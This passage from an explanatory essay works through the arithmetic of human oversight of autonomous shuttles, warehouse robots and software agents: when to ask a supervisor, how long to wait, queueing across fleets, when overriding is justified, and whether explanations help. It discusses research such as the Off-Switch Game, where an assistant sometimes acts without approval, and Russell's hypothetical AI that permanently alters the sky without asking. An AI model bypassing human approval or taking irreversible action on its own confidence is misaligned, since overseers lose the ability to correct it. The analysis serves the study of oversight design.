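Suppose the expected harm is 1.8 if she answers in the first three seconds, because she has barely looked at the street, and still 1.0 if she answers later. Waiting four seconds now gives a total of 2.05, slightly worse than not asking. The software's best option is to wait 0.8 seconds, which reduces the harm only to about 1.98.

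Suppose the shuttle approaches the lorry more slowly, which halves the harm from waiting. Under the stopping rule, the software would give up after 1.6 seconds, because the next answer would probably be hasty, and the total expected harm would be 1.97. If the software waits for eight seconds instead, it gets past the period of hasty answers and the total falls to 1.86. When answers improve with time, the designer has to work out the expected harm for each possible time limit, rather than only compare the harm and benefit of waiting one more second.

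A visible countdown could also make every answer worse. If the pressure of a four-second limit raised the harm of the supervisor's answer from 1.0 to 1.6, the total would be 2.02, and again the shuttle would do better not to ask.

### Buying time

Slowing down early is a way to buy time. Scerri and colleagues show that such an action is worthwhile when it reduces expected waiting costs by more than the harm it adds. For the shuttle, suppose that braking gently after four seconds of silence resets the waiting cost to its starting level. The software then faces the original problem, with an expected harm of 1.69 instead of the 2.0 from acting alone. Braking is therefore worthwhile if it adds less than 0.31. If it adds 0.1, the expected harm of the whole sequence falls from 1.69 to 1.59.

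The benefit is greatest when the chance of an answer is neither very low nor very high. With a response rate of 0.02 per second, the extra four seconds would be worth less than 0.01, because the supervisor would probably still not have answered. With a rate of 2 per second, she would almost always answer before the shuttle needed to brake.

Repeated delays can be a mistake even when each one seems to do little harm, as with the assistant that postponed one meeting almost 50 times. Its replacement used a Markov decision process, a standard method for planning a sequence of actions when their results are uncertain. The new version penalized each further postponement more heavily, so it ranked one long delay above many short ones.

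The new assistants ran around the clock for about seven months in 2000 and monitored nearly 700 meetings. Scerri and colleagues report that the assistants never repeated the earlier failures and that their remaining mistakes were mostly small, such as asking a few minutes too early. These results are encouraging, but the researchers were assessing their own system and had no independent measure of the right decision. They also assumed that users' answers were always correct, which is a bigger assumption for a remote driver than for someone asked whether he will attend his own meeting.

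The complicated planning wasn't always necessary. The conditions for choosing speakers hardly changed from week to week, and a three-line program that asked and then acted closed the bidding at nearly the same times as the full method.

### When nobody answers

Once the time limit passes, the software can proceed with its plan, fall back, or gain more time. It should choose whichever has the lowest expected harm at that moment. On the fast road described earlier, stopping behind the lorry had an expected harm of 3.6, so the shuttle should proceed if it can't brake gently. In the quiet lane, stopping had an expected harm of 1.2, so the shuttle should stop.

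The software should also wait less when it has a good fallback. In the quiet lane, an answer from the supervisor is only 0.2 better than stopping, so the software should wait less than a second before it stops. It can keep asking the supervisor after stopping.

The system should not treat silence as approval. The supervisor may have seen the plan and agreed with it, but she may also be dealing with another vehicle, still be thinking, or have lost her connection. Suppose the screen shows that the shuttle will pass in four seconds unless she objects, and she would object to one plan in ten if she looked at it properly. If she has a 55% chance of reacting in time, her silence lowers the probability that she would object to this plan from 10% to 4.8%. If she is so busy that she has only a 10% chance of reacting in time, her silence is hardly evidence of approval, because it lowers that probability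 only to 9.1%.

The shuttle may still be right to proceed, but only because proceeding is the least harmful option left. The company should record the request as unanswered. If it records an approval, anyone who later checks how often supervisors agree with the software will count plans that nobody looked at as agreement.

Software agents can often avoid the problem because a delay does little harm. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises developers to require explicit confirmation before irreversible actions such as deleting files or making purchases. During a long task, the agent can pause, email someone, and resume only when that person approves. In a survey in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 66% of deployed agents could take minutes or longer to respond, and another 17% had no explicit limit. Most worked in the background on tasks such as preparing requests for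 insurance approval.

Those figures describe how long people will wait for an agent. They don't directly measure how long an agent can wait for a person, whose approval might not come until Monday. Pausing halfway through a job can also do harm, as with the half-finished database migration, so it is safer for the agent to ask before the first irreversible step than between two of them.

### One supervisor with many machines

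The response rate depends on how many other requests the supervisor is handling. If she oversees several shuttles, each prompt may have to wait behind others. *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018) describes how requests from a large team of robots can overwhelm an operator, who then becomes the bottleneck.

Suppose each shuttle sends a prompt every 100 seconds on average, at random times. The supervisor answers them in order, taking five seconds on average, and every prompt stays in the queue until she does. Under standard queueing assumptions, the response rate that each shuttle experiences is 0.2 minus 0.01 for every shuttle she supervises. The other figures are those of the original example:

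| Shuttles | Time she is busy | Answer within 4 seconds | Best time limit | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 53% | 3.8 seconds | 1.71 |
| 5 | 25% | 45% | 3 seconds | 1.81 |
| 10 | 50% | 33% | 2 seconds | 1.91 |
| 15 | 75% | 18% | 1 second | 1.98 |

Asking the supervisor reduces the expected harm by 0.29 when she has one shuttle, but by only 0.09 when she has ten, even though she is still idle half the time. With twenty shuttles, the queue would grow without limit.

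An operator's average workload is therefore a poor guide to whether she will answer in time. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates this average for laboratory robots that occasionally need rescuing, by multiplying the number of robots by the ratio of intervention time to running time. Ten robots would occupy one operator for between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. The paper warns that these averages don't limit how many alerts can coincide or how long robots may wait. The estimate also comes from measurements of single robots, not of an operator looking after ten.

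More machines usually mean more requests, but not always in proportion. In the simulation in *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026), the average number of staff interventions rose from 23.8 with one robot to 64.0 with six. Under a policy that gave the robots more of the work, it rose from 62.0 to 184.8.

Requests also tend to arrive together, because the same fog or power cut affects many vehicles. During the San Francisco blackout, for example, Waymo had a backlog of requests. The table's figures are valid only if shuttles need help independently, so they would be far too optimistic during a blackout like that.

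Some operators want machines to queue for human attention. *Human-in-the-Loop Task and Motion Planning for Imitation Learning* (2023) describes a system in which one person demonstrates tasks to a fleet of robot arms large enough to keep her always busy. This makes sense when an arm can wait without harming anyone. If a company used the same formula to staff a control room, prompts would nearly always have to wait.

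The order of the queue matters too. *Respect Your Emotion* (2019) proposes serving robots first if the advantage of help falls quickly while they wait. Suppose one shuttle is standing in the oncoming lane, where each second of waiting adds 0.3 to the harm, and another is parked behind a lorry, where each second adds 0.02. If the supervisor takes five seconds over each, dealing with the parked shuttle first adds 1.5 to the harm of the other, while dealing with it second adds only 0.1 to its own. She should also be able to discard prompts from shuttles that have already acted, since answering those delays the rest.

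### When there is no time to ask

Some dangers develop too fast for any exchange of messages. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) measured how long language models controlling a humanoid robot took to respond to a command. The fastest model typically took 1.3 seconds and the others about four to six, but one of the safety tests allowed only half a second. The paper concludes that simpler monitors on board the robot must handle protective stops.

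A car's automation may detect a danger before the driver, who may have only half a second to react. In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) asked whether the machine should then warn the driver or act by itself. This reverses the usual override, because the machine is correcting the person. The answer depends on how much time is left, as it did in Inagaki's earlier model of the rejected take-off.

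They first consider a driver who is late. The car ahead brakes sharply and he hasn't responded. Let u be the probability that the computer recognises an unsafe situation, n the probability that it correctly recognises that the driver isn't braking, and w the probability that he brakes in time after a warning. If the computer's two judgements fail independently, the chances of preventing the accident are:

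- Warning: u × n × w
- Automatic braking: u × n

Automatic braking therefore prevents at least as many accidents as a warning does, and more if drivers sometimes ignore warnings or respond too late. With invented values of 0.95 for u, 0.98 for n and 0.7 for w, a warning prevents 65% of accidents and automatic braking prevents 93%.

The computer can also mistakenly detect danger on a safe road. If it does so with probability f, a false warning and false braking each have probability f × n, but they cause different harm. A false warning is annoying, and the driver may learn to ignore the next one, while braking for no reason may cause someone to run into the back of the car.

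Inagaki and Sheridan compare probabilities without quantifying the harms, so their formulas don't settle whether automatic braking or a warning is better. Suppose there are 1,000 false detections for every 100 real emergencies, and a collision has a harm of 100. Automatic braking prevents 28 more collisions than warnings do, which avoids 2,800 in harm. Braking is better only if a false braking causes, on average, less than 2.8 more harm than a false warning. If one in 20 false brakings causes a rear-end collision with a harm of 30, the average is 1.5, and braking is better. If one in ten does, the average is 3.0, and warnings are better.

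The computer can reduce false detections by waiting longer before it decides. Waiting is less of a problem for automatic braking than for a warning, because a late warning leaves the driver less time to react. Early warnings, however, can lead drivers to stop judging the danger themselves. Itoh's *Human Monitoring-Based Driving Support* describes simulator research in which some drivers began to wait for the alarm and braked much later when it failed to sound.

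### Blocking a mistaken lane change

Inagaki and Sheridan also consider a driver who is about to change lanes without noticing a faster car coming up behind. The computer can warn him, or it can protect him in one of two ways. Soft protection makes the steering wheel stiffer, but he can still turn it by pushing harder. Under hard protection, his steering has no effect for a while, so he can't change lanes.

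Here the computer has to detect his intention, for example from how often he looks in the side mirror. Let a be the probability that it does, and s the probability that he gives up when the wheel stiffens. With invented values of 0.9 for both, and u and w as before, the options compare as follows:

| Support | Chance of preventing the accident | Effect if the lane is actually clear |
|---|---|---|
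| Warning | a × u × w = 0.60 | Annoys the driver |
| Soft protection | a × u × s = 0.77 | He has to push harder |
| Hard protection | a × u = 0.86 | He can't make a safe lane change |

Hard protection prevents the most accidents if the computer is right, but it is the worst option if the computer is wrong. Soft protection gives up some of that safety so that the driver can correct the computer's mistakes. How often the driver should be able to override the computer depends on which of them is more likely to be wrong when they disagree.

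*Support by Warning or by Action* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2007) describes the simulator experiment behind this analysis. The experiment compared warnings, automatic action and no support. Both kinds of support prevented accidents. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking but were reluctant to accept hard protection against a lane change, even though it prevented more accidents than warnings did. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people don't mind a machine doing what they have failed to do, but object when it prevents them from doing what they want.

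The computer in the experiment made no errors, so the drivers' reluctance wasn't a reaction to false alarms. Drivers have a better reason to object to real systems, which do make errors. The two situations also differed in ways other than whether the machine acted or forbade an action, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

People may get better at working with such a system. Muslim and Itoh (2021), in *Long-Term Evaluation of Drivers' Behavioral Adaptation to an Adaptive Collision Avoidance System*, had 42 people drive in a simulator once a week for a month. The system stiffened the wheel for most hazards and took over the steering when another car was in the blind spot. In each session the drivers faced 168 dangerous lane changes between them:

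| Session | Crashes |
|---|---|
| No support | 77 |
| Support, with a short written explanation | 26 |
| Support, after training with an illustrated manual | 8 |
| Support, after practical training | 0 |

The system's design stayed the same throughout, so it could do more than its first results showed. But every driver went through the sessions in the same order, so Muslim and Itoh can't separate the effect of training from that of practice. By the fourth week, the drivers may also have learned to expect a car in the next lane.

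Even a correct intervention can fail if the driver doesn't know what it is for. In a test of soft protection that Itoh describes, ten drivers each faced four situations. They had 18 accidents without support, four with warnings and two with soft protection. Itoh thinks one of those two may have happened because there were two cars behind, one of them hidden in the blind spot. When the wheel stiffened, the driver apparently took it as a warning about the distant car in his mirror, steered against the resistance and hit the hidden car.

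## When the machine gives no reasons

The driver who steered against the stiffened wheel could tell that the computer's plan differed from his, but not why. A shuttle supervisor is often in the same position. Her screen shows that the shuttle is about to pass the lorry, but doesn't explain why. If she would have kept the shuttle waiting, the difference is still evidence that she may be wrong. The strength of that evidence depends on how often she and the shuttle are each right.

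### What a bare disagreement shows

Suppose either passing or waiting is right, and each is equally likely to be right before anyone looks. The shuttle chooses correctly 95% of the time and the supervisor 80%, and their errors are independent.

The supervisor and the shuttle disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. The supervisor alone is wrong in 0.95 × 0.20 = 19% of cases, and the shuttle alone is wrong in 0.05 × 0.80 = 4%. So when they disagree, the shuttle is right with probability 19/23, or about 0.83.

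If she overrides it every time they disagree, she will spoil 4.75 good decisions for each bad one she corrects. Ignoring any harm from the takeover itself, overriding reduces expected harm only if the shuttle's error would do more than 4.75 times as much harm as hers. That may well be true when the shuttle plans to pass and she would wait, because its error could cause a head-on collision and hers a short delay. She should then veto the pass even though she is probably wrong. If the shuttle plans to wait and she would pass, the harms are reversed, and she should almost never override it.

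Dividing the shuttle's odds of being right, 19 to 1, by the supervisor's, 4 to 1, gives the same answer, 4.75 to 1. This method makes it easy to allow for other facts. If the lane is clear nine times out of ten and the shuttle plans to pass, its odds are multiplied by 9, to about 43 to 1. The supervisor's 80% is also only an average. If she can see a van plainly, and is right 99% of the time in such cases, her odds are 99 to 1. If passing and waiting are again equally likely to be right, the shuttle would then be right in only 16% of their disagreements.

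### The broken leg

The supervisor may also know something that makes the shuttle less reliable than usual. Suppose she knows that mud has blocked one of its sensors, which reduces its accuracy to 50%. The shuttle alone is now right in 10% of cases and she alone is right in 40%, so when they disagree, the shuttle is right 20% of the time. She should override it unless her own error would do more than four times as much harm as the shuttle's.

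In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' judgement with statistical formulas, and described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor is 90% likely to go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction, however good the formula usually is. Broken legs are so rare that the data behind the formula may not include any.

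A broken leg is easy to verify, the formula leaves it out, and it almost settles the question by itself. The same is true of a muddy sensor, but not of a vague feeling that the street looks wrong. Meehl thought people should rarely depart from a good formula, because they tend to find too many exceptions. The weaker bail judges may have made this mistake by giving too much weight to an out-of-state address.

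The supervisor can override the shuttle without being certain about the mud. If a share s of her suspicions are correct, the shuttle's average accuracy in the cases where she suspects mud is 0.95 − 0.45s. This is below her own 80% when s is more than one third, so if the harms are equal, she should then override whenever she suspects mud.

### Shared errors

The supervisor watches the street through the shuttle's cameras, so the same glare may mislead them both. Suppose both are wrong in 4% of cases, instead of the 1% that independence implies, while their overall accuracy stays the same. The shuttle alone is then wrong in only 1% of cases:

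| Situation | Only the machine is right | Only the person is right | Machine right when they disagree | Harm ratio needed to override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 19% | 4% | 83% | 4.75 |
| Blocked sensor | 10% | 40% | 20% | 0.25 |
| Shared errors | 16% | 1% | 94% | 16 |

If the shuttle and its operator tend to make the same mistakes, she has more reason to leave it alone when they disagree, because most of its mistakes occur when she agrees with it. If she shared all of its mistakes, she would never be right to override it. A separate roadside camera might therefore help her more than a sharper picture from the shuttle's own camera.

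Agreement between the shuttle and its supervisor also becomes less reassuring. When their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1.3% of the cases where they agree. When they share errors, this rises to 4.8%, almost the same as the shuttle's error rate without a supervisor.

People don't seem to allow for this. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI model. Some participants also saw what the model concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not these two assessments agreed. Participants who saw the assessments agree were still more likely to follow the advice, while seeing them disagree made no difference. Agreement may well be informative outside the experiment,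 so the participants may have applied a sensible habit where it didn't work.

### A hazard only the robot can see

In Meehl's example, the person has the missing fact. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) examines a case where the person and the machine each have private information. A warehouse robot proposes to take an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors show whether the shelf's bracket is sound, which the operator can't see from the floor. She knows how bad each outcome would be for her, and the robot doesn't.

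Tong counts benefits as positive and harms as negative, and gives stopping the robot a value of zero:

| Outcome | Value to the operator | Chance if the bracket is sound | Chance if it is broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack topples | −1,000 | 0% | 70% |
| Item dropped | −700 | 0% | 20% |
| Normal pick | 0 | 5% | 10% |
| Faster, slightly misaligned | +200 | 15% | 0% |
| 30% faster | +500 | 80% | 0% |
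| Expected value | | +430 | −840 |

The operator thinks there is a 30% chance that the bracket is broken. By her estimate, the expected value of the robot's plan is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49, so she lets the robot proceed. She would stop it only if she put the chance above 430/(430 + 840), or 34%. In Tong's example the bracket is broken, so the plan is worth −840, and the robot has sensor readings that show the break.

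In this model the operator can intervene only when the robot asks for a review, and each request reduces the payoff by 100. If she treats requests as routine, a request doesn't change her estimate of 30%, and she approves the plan. Asking would then reduce the payoff without changing her decision, so the robot doesn't ask, and the stack will probably topple. This happens even though the robot is trying to achieve what the operator wants.

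The remedy is an agreement that the robot will ask only when the bracket is broken. A request then raises her estimate of the chance that it is broken from 30% to 100%, the plan's expected value falls to −840, and she stops the plan. The robot doesn't have to explain its request, as long as she knows under what condition it asks.

Asking can still be a waste, because another operator might value speed so highly that she would accept the risk. The robot puts the chance that this operator would want to stop at 50%. Compared with never asking, the agreement gains

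0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96

per proposal on average. Asking is worthwhile whenever the chance that she would want to stop is above 100/840, or about 12%. The 30% affects how often the robot asks but not whether asking is worthwhile, because by then the robot has already inspected the bracket.

The agreement works only if requests are selective. If the robot asks about every shelf, a request contains no information, so the operator goes back to her estimate of 30% and every request loses 100. If it asks about all the broken brackets and some of the sound ones, she will also stop some good retrievals. With Tong's figures, the gain disappears once the robot asks about 44% of the sound brackets.

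Without an agreement, the operator may learn from experience. A broken bracket leads to a toppled stack or a dropped item 90% of the time and a sound one never does, so she would learn quickly, but only after an accident. The robot can also ask when it expects her to approve anyway, so that she takes its next request seriously. Tong shows that this can be better than never asking, but the chance that she would want to stop has to be slightly above 12% because the benefit comes later.

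Tong's results are mathematical, and nobody has shown that real operators would respond to requests this way. The model also assumes that the robot reads the bracket correctly. If it detected only 80% of broken brackets, its silence would lower the operator's estimate from 30% to about 8%, and she would be less likely to stop the robot when it had missed a broken bracket.

### When asking permission makes things worse

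Tong's robot should have asked for a review, but in other cases a machine does better by not asking. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) study an AI assistant that can act immediately, wait for a person's approval or shut itself down. Their model extends the Off-Switch Game, in which the person knows everything the AI knows.

In their main example, someone wants to delete files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has some code for the job, and only the assistant knows whether it is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it has a payoff of zero:

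| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits for approval. With version 1.0, approving would gain 3 or lose 5 with equal probability, so the user refuses. With version 2.0, approving gains 2 on average, so she approves. The expected payoff over the four combinations is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The assistant can do better by running legacy code immediately and asking the human only about modern code. It then gains 3 when legacy code runs on version 1.0, which she would have refused to allow. It still loses 1 when legacy code runs on version 2.0, but she would have approved that anyway. The expected payoff rises to 7/4.

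The user has reasoned correctly throughout, and the assistant wants the same result she does. Always deferring to her is worse for both because she has to decide without knowing the type of code. If the assistant could tell her the type, she would choose correctly every time and the payoff would be 2.

Garber and colleagues prove that if one party knows everything relevant that the other knows, the first can make every decision alone without loss. They also show that when communication is limited, an assistant that can tell a person more should not always defer to her more often.

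In their example, the assistant can be in any of three situations. Suppose two of them have a 5% chance each, and acting at the wrong moment in either does great harm. In the third, which has a 90% chance, acting is beneficial on average. The person has separate information about when acting is safe. The best policy depends on how many different messages the assistant can send:

| Messages available | How often the assistant waits for approval | Expected payoff |
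|---|---|---|
| One, which carries no information | Always | 7.5 |
| Two | 10% of the time | 9.9 |
| Three | Always | 10.4 |

With two messages, the assistant does best to use one for each dangerous situation and act alone in the common one. If it also waited in the common situation, it would have to reuse a message, and the person couldn't be sure what it meant. With three messages, it can describe every situation, so it can always wait.

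The table raises one of Garber and colleagues' payoffs by half. With their original figures, an assistant with two messages could do equally well by always waiting, a policy they left out of their proof. The change removes the tie, so their conclusion holds.

More communication never lowers the best possible payoff in this model, so waiting less often isn't a loss by that measure. It may still be a loss in practice because, as Garber and colleagues point out, the payoff can leave out things people care about. They also assume that asking doesn't reduce the payoff, that there is only one decision, and that the person is rational. Their results show that requiring approval for everything can do harm when the approver can't see what matters. The results don't show that software agents should ask less often, because Garber and colleagues don't know how often such cases occur.

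### When an explanation is worth waiting for

Tong's robot could explain what it had found instead of only asking for a review. If the operator learned the state of the bracket every time, she would stop the robot only when the bracket was broken. The expected value would rise from 49 to 0.7 × 430 = 301, so the explanation would be worth 252. An explanation that revealed only half of the broken brackets would be worth 126.

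An explanation is worth less when the decision is already clear. If only 1% of brackets were broken, a perfect explanation would rarely change what she did, so it would be worth 8.4. If she lost 100 by interrupting other work to read it, she would do better to let the robot carry on.

Reading an explanation also takes time. In the earlier example of the shuttle waiting behind the lorry, waiting added harm at a rate of 0.05t per second after t seconds. An explanation that takes six seconds to read would add 0.9 to the expected harm, nearly half the 2.0 from letting the shuttle act on its own. A signal that the supervisor can read in two seconds would add only 0.1.

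These calculations assume that an explanation helps people tell good plans from bad ones. If explanations just make every plan sound more convincing, asking for one can do harm even when it causes no delay.

### Whether explanations help people reject wrong advice

In the used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues also gave some participants written explanations of the advice. The table shows how each group responded when the advice was right and when it was wrong:

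| What participants saw | Followed correct advice | Rejected wrong advice | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 68% | 44% | 62% |
| Advice and separate assessments | 72% | 36% | 63% |
| Advice and explanation | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| All of these | 77% | 35% | 67% |

Explanations improved people's decisions only because people accepted more advice and the advice was usually right. They didn't help people reject wrong advice. Rejections fell slightly after explanations, but that could be due to chance. There was clearer evidence that the separate assessments reduced rejections.

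Every group would have done better by always following the AI, which was right 75% of the time. When participants overrode the AI, it was right in 68% of cases. Random overrides would have made that figure 75%, so participants chose slightly better than chance, but they still reversed more than two correct decisions for each wrong one they corrected.

Counting harm instead of mistakes can change the ranking of the displays. Compared with advice alone, the fullest display led people to accept 7.2 more correct recommendations and 2.0 more wrong ones in every 100 decisions. If accepting a wrong recommendation does more than 3.6 times the harm of rejecting a correct one, that display increases expected harm even though it reduces mistakes.

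Other recent experiments have had similar results. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether students would pass a course or whether people earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a language model's prediction, and most also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Explanations made people follow the model more often whether it was right or wrong, and accuracy did not change meaningfully. The more persuasive explanations also seemed to slow people down and make them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones, but that analysis wasn't planned in advance.

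*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) examines what people do when an AI disagrees with a choice they have already made. Among participants who had no previous experience of AI and read text explanations, 76.7% switched when they were wrong and the AI was right, and 73.3% switched when they were right and the AI was wrong. The explanations gave them almost no help in deciding when to switch.

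Part of the problem may be that people read the explanation instead of checking the plan. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked people's eyes while they considered an AI's advice about a shift plan. Explanations drew their attention away from the plan, but people accepted about as much advice as before. If the same happens to the shuttle's supervisor, she may be reading why the lane is clear while a van drives into view.

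Explanations can do better when they direct people to evidence they can check. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment, explanations picked out the relevant parts of the evidence and described how they supported the AI's verdict. People who saw these explanations didn't accept more wrong advice than people who saw none. This suggests that such explanations avoid one kind of harm, but it doesn't show that they help people catch errors. The paper also warns that a system could mislead people by selecting only the evidence that supports its answer.

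Some participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) said they checked whether the AI's decision contradicted the evidence, and others said they looked for faulty logic in its explanations. These self-reports show how someone might catch an error, but not how often people do. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which explanations of cause and effect helped people recognise when an AI was wrong.

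The shuttle's supervisor can check an explanation such as "the lorry's hazard lights are on and the oncoming lane is clear for 80 metres", but not "the manoeuvre is safe in current traffic". Even a checkable explanation helps only if her view would reveal the mistake. If she is watching through the same camera that missed the van, she will probably confirm the error.

### Confidence, sensor status and predicted consequences

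The shuttle could instead show how likely its choice is to be right. Suppose its average accuracy of 95% comes from being right 99% of the time in nine cases out of ten and 59% of the time in the rest. If the supervisor is still right 80% of the time in both groups, the shuttle is right in 96% of their disagreements when its confidence is high and 26% when it is low. She could read this single number in a second and use it to decide which disagreements deserve an override.

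There is some evidence that people make better decisions when they see a measure of a model's uncertainty as well as its prediction. Marusich and colleagues cite their own 2024 experiment, which found this, and contrast it with a 2021 study in which adding explanations to predictions didn't improve accuracy. The two experiments didn't directly compare uncertainty with explanations, so they don't show how much better a confidence display would be for a supervisor with four seconds to decide.

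The confidence number also has to be calibrated, which means choices shown at 59% confidence are right about 59% of the time. Calibration on ordinary streets may not hold in unusual conditions. A shuttle with mud on a sensor may mistake the mud for an empty lane and report high confidence.

A warning that the sensor is blocked would help in that case. The supervisor would know the fact that reduced the shuttle's accuracy to 50% in the broken-leg calculation, without the software having to explain how it chose its plan. But the warning has to be relevant to the decision. A blocked rear camera may hardly affect a pass, and if the display shows the same red light for every fault, she may override good plans. Mishra and colleagues similarly suggest that when assessments conflict, the system should state what the conflict means for its reliability instead of only showing that the conflict exists.

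The shuttle could also show its predictions, for example that it will spend six seconds in the oncoming lane and that the nearest car is 15 seconds away. This suits cases like Tong's, where the machine can estimate the chance of each outcome and the person knows how bad each would be. The warehouse operator doesn't need to know what a bracket is if the robot reports a 70% chance that the stack will topple. She can weigh that risk by her own values, so the robot doesn't have to estimate them.

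The company can also compare the shuttle's predictions with what happens. If the shuttle regularly predicts six seconds in the oncoming lane and takes nine, supervisors can allow for the difference on the next pass. This correction doesn't help when the shuttle hasn't detected a car. The shuttle will then predict an empty lane, perhaps with high confidence, and a supervisor who can see the car should stop the shuttle.

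## Not knowing which option is better

Even with a reliable confidence display for the shuttle's plan, the supervisor may be unsure how well she would drive. Suppose the plan for passing the lorry has an expected harm of 2.0. Driving past it herself has an expected harm of 1.0 if her video link stays steady and 3.5 if the picture keeps freezing, including the expected harm of the takeover itself. She thinks the two conditions are equally likely.

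The human alternative then averages (1.0 + 3.5)/2 = 2.25, which is more than the shuttle's 2.0, so she should leave the shuttle alone. She should make the same choice if she knew that her driving had an expected harm of exactly 2.25, or if the two possible figures were 0.25 and 4.25, so her uncertainty about the link is not itself a reason to leave the shuttle alone. The choice is also the same whether the shuttle's 2.0 is a firm figure or an even chance of 0 and 4.0.

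If only expected harm counts and a person can't learn anything more, widening an estimate of harm without changing its average gives her no added reason to override the machine or to leave it alone. This contradicts two common reactions to uncertainty, that she should take charge whenever nobody knows what the machine will do and that she should keep her hands off unless she is sure. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) makes a similar point about software that is uncertain about its goal. As long as the software has no way to learn more, it can replace the range of possible goals with their average and behave exactly as before.

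### The value of finding out first

The supervisor may be able to test the link before she decides. If it is steady, she takes over, and the expected harm is 1.0. If it is bad, she leaves the shuttle alone, and the expected harm is 2.0. The average is 1.5, compared with 2.0 if she has to choose without the test. The difference, 0.5, is the value of information. She should accept the delay if it adds less than 0.5 to the harm, which means waiting less than about four and a half seconds at the rate of harm used earlier for the shuttle.

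If the chance of a steady link is q, the expected harm of the human alternative is 3.5 − 2.5q. This equals the shuttle's 2.0 when q is 60%. The value of learning the truth changes with q as follows:

| Chance of a steady link | Best choice now | Expected harm now | Expected harm after learning | Value of learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Machine's plan | 2.00 | 1.90 | 0.10 |
| 30% | Machine's plan | 2.00 | 1.70 | 0.30 |
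| 50% | Machine's plan | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 60% | Either | 2.00 | 1.40 | 0.60 |
| 70% | Override | 1.75 | 1.30 | 0.45 |
| 90% | Override | 1.25 | 1.10 | 0.15 |

Learning which figure is right is worth most at the break-even point, where the supervisor has no reason to prefer either option. It can also be worth more when the possible figures are further apart. If they are 0.25 and 4.25, the machine's plan is still the better choice at even odds, but learning the right one is now worth 0.875.

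A real test will sometimes be wrong. If the link is as likely to be steady as not, a test that is right 80% of the time is worth 0.25. A test that is right 60% of the time could never improve her choice, so it is worth nothing, even if it is free and instant. A good result would raise the chance of a steady link only to 60%, where overriding is no better than leaving the shuttle alone.

She could also repeat the test. Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, analysed choices where a person can, at each stage, either act or gather more information, which adds to the loss. The first 80% test reduces the supervisor's expected harm by 0.25, before counting the harm from testing. After a good result, a second test would reduce it by only 0.08, because she would usually override anyway. If each test adds 0.15 to the harm, she should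 test once and act on the result.

The mathematician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information can't make a decision worse on average. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, explains that the theorem assumes the person minimises expected harm (or maximises expected benefit), is certain that she will revise her probabilities correctly, and has the same options after getting the information as before. The theorem then holds because she can always do what she would have done without the information. The last assumption often fails on the road, where the gap in the oncoming lane may close while she tests her link.

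### Irreversible choices

Sometimes a supervisor can find out which option is better only by taking control. Suppose she can't test the link beforehand but will know whether it is steady soon after she takes over. If she can't hand control back, overriding still has an expected harm of 2.25. If she can hand it back, at an added harm of 0.3, she will keep driving on a steady link and return control on a bad one. The expected harm of overriding is then 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 2.3 = 1.65, so she should override.

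Being able to hand back control therefore reduces expected harm by 0.6, which is its option value. The 0.3 must include all harm that occurs before the shuttle is driving itself again, including any she causes before she notices the frozen picture. If that total rises to 1.0, overriding is no better than leaving the shuttle alone.

The machine's plan can have option value too. If the supervisor could let the shuttle start, watch the link, and take over later with only 0.3 of extra harm, the expected harm would again be 1.65. Reversibility would then give her no reason to prefer either starting point. It favours the override only if switching away from the override adds less harm than switching away from the machine's plan, or if she can learn more before it is too late to switch.

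If she will never learn anything more, irreversibility adds nothing to the calculation. A permanent injury is worse than a temporary one, but the harm estimate should already account for how long the injury lasts.

People may also be wrong about what to count when they estimate a very large harm. Neth discusses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI considers stopping climate change with a plan that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the AI is confident that people would approve, it may go ahead without asking, and nobody could reverse the result if they objected. A trial that people could stop would let them discover what they had left out of the estimate.

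### Biased estimates

Uncertainty also matters when it hides a bias in the supervisor's estimate. Suppose she puts the chance of a steady link at 70%, which favours an override. Her records show that when she was this confident in the past, the link held only 55% of the time. At 55%, the human alternative has an expected harm of 2.125, and she should leave the shuttle alone. The decision changes because the probability is lower, and it would change even if she were certain of the 55%.

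A supervisor can make systematic mistakes even if her estimates are right on average. Suppose the shuttle's plan always has an expected harm of 2.0 and her alternative always has 2.25. She overestimates the harm of the shuttle's plan by 1.0 half the time and underestimates it by 1.0 the other half. She overrides only when she overestimates it at 3.0, so every override adds 0.25 to the expected harm. To correct for this, she needs to know how harmful the plan turns out to be on average when she estimates 3.0.

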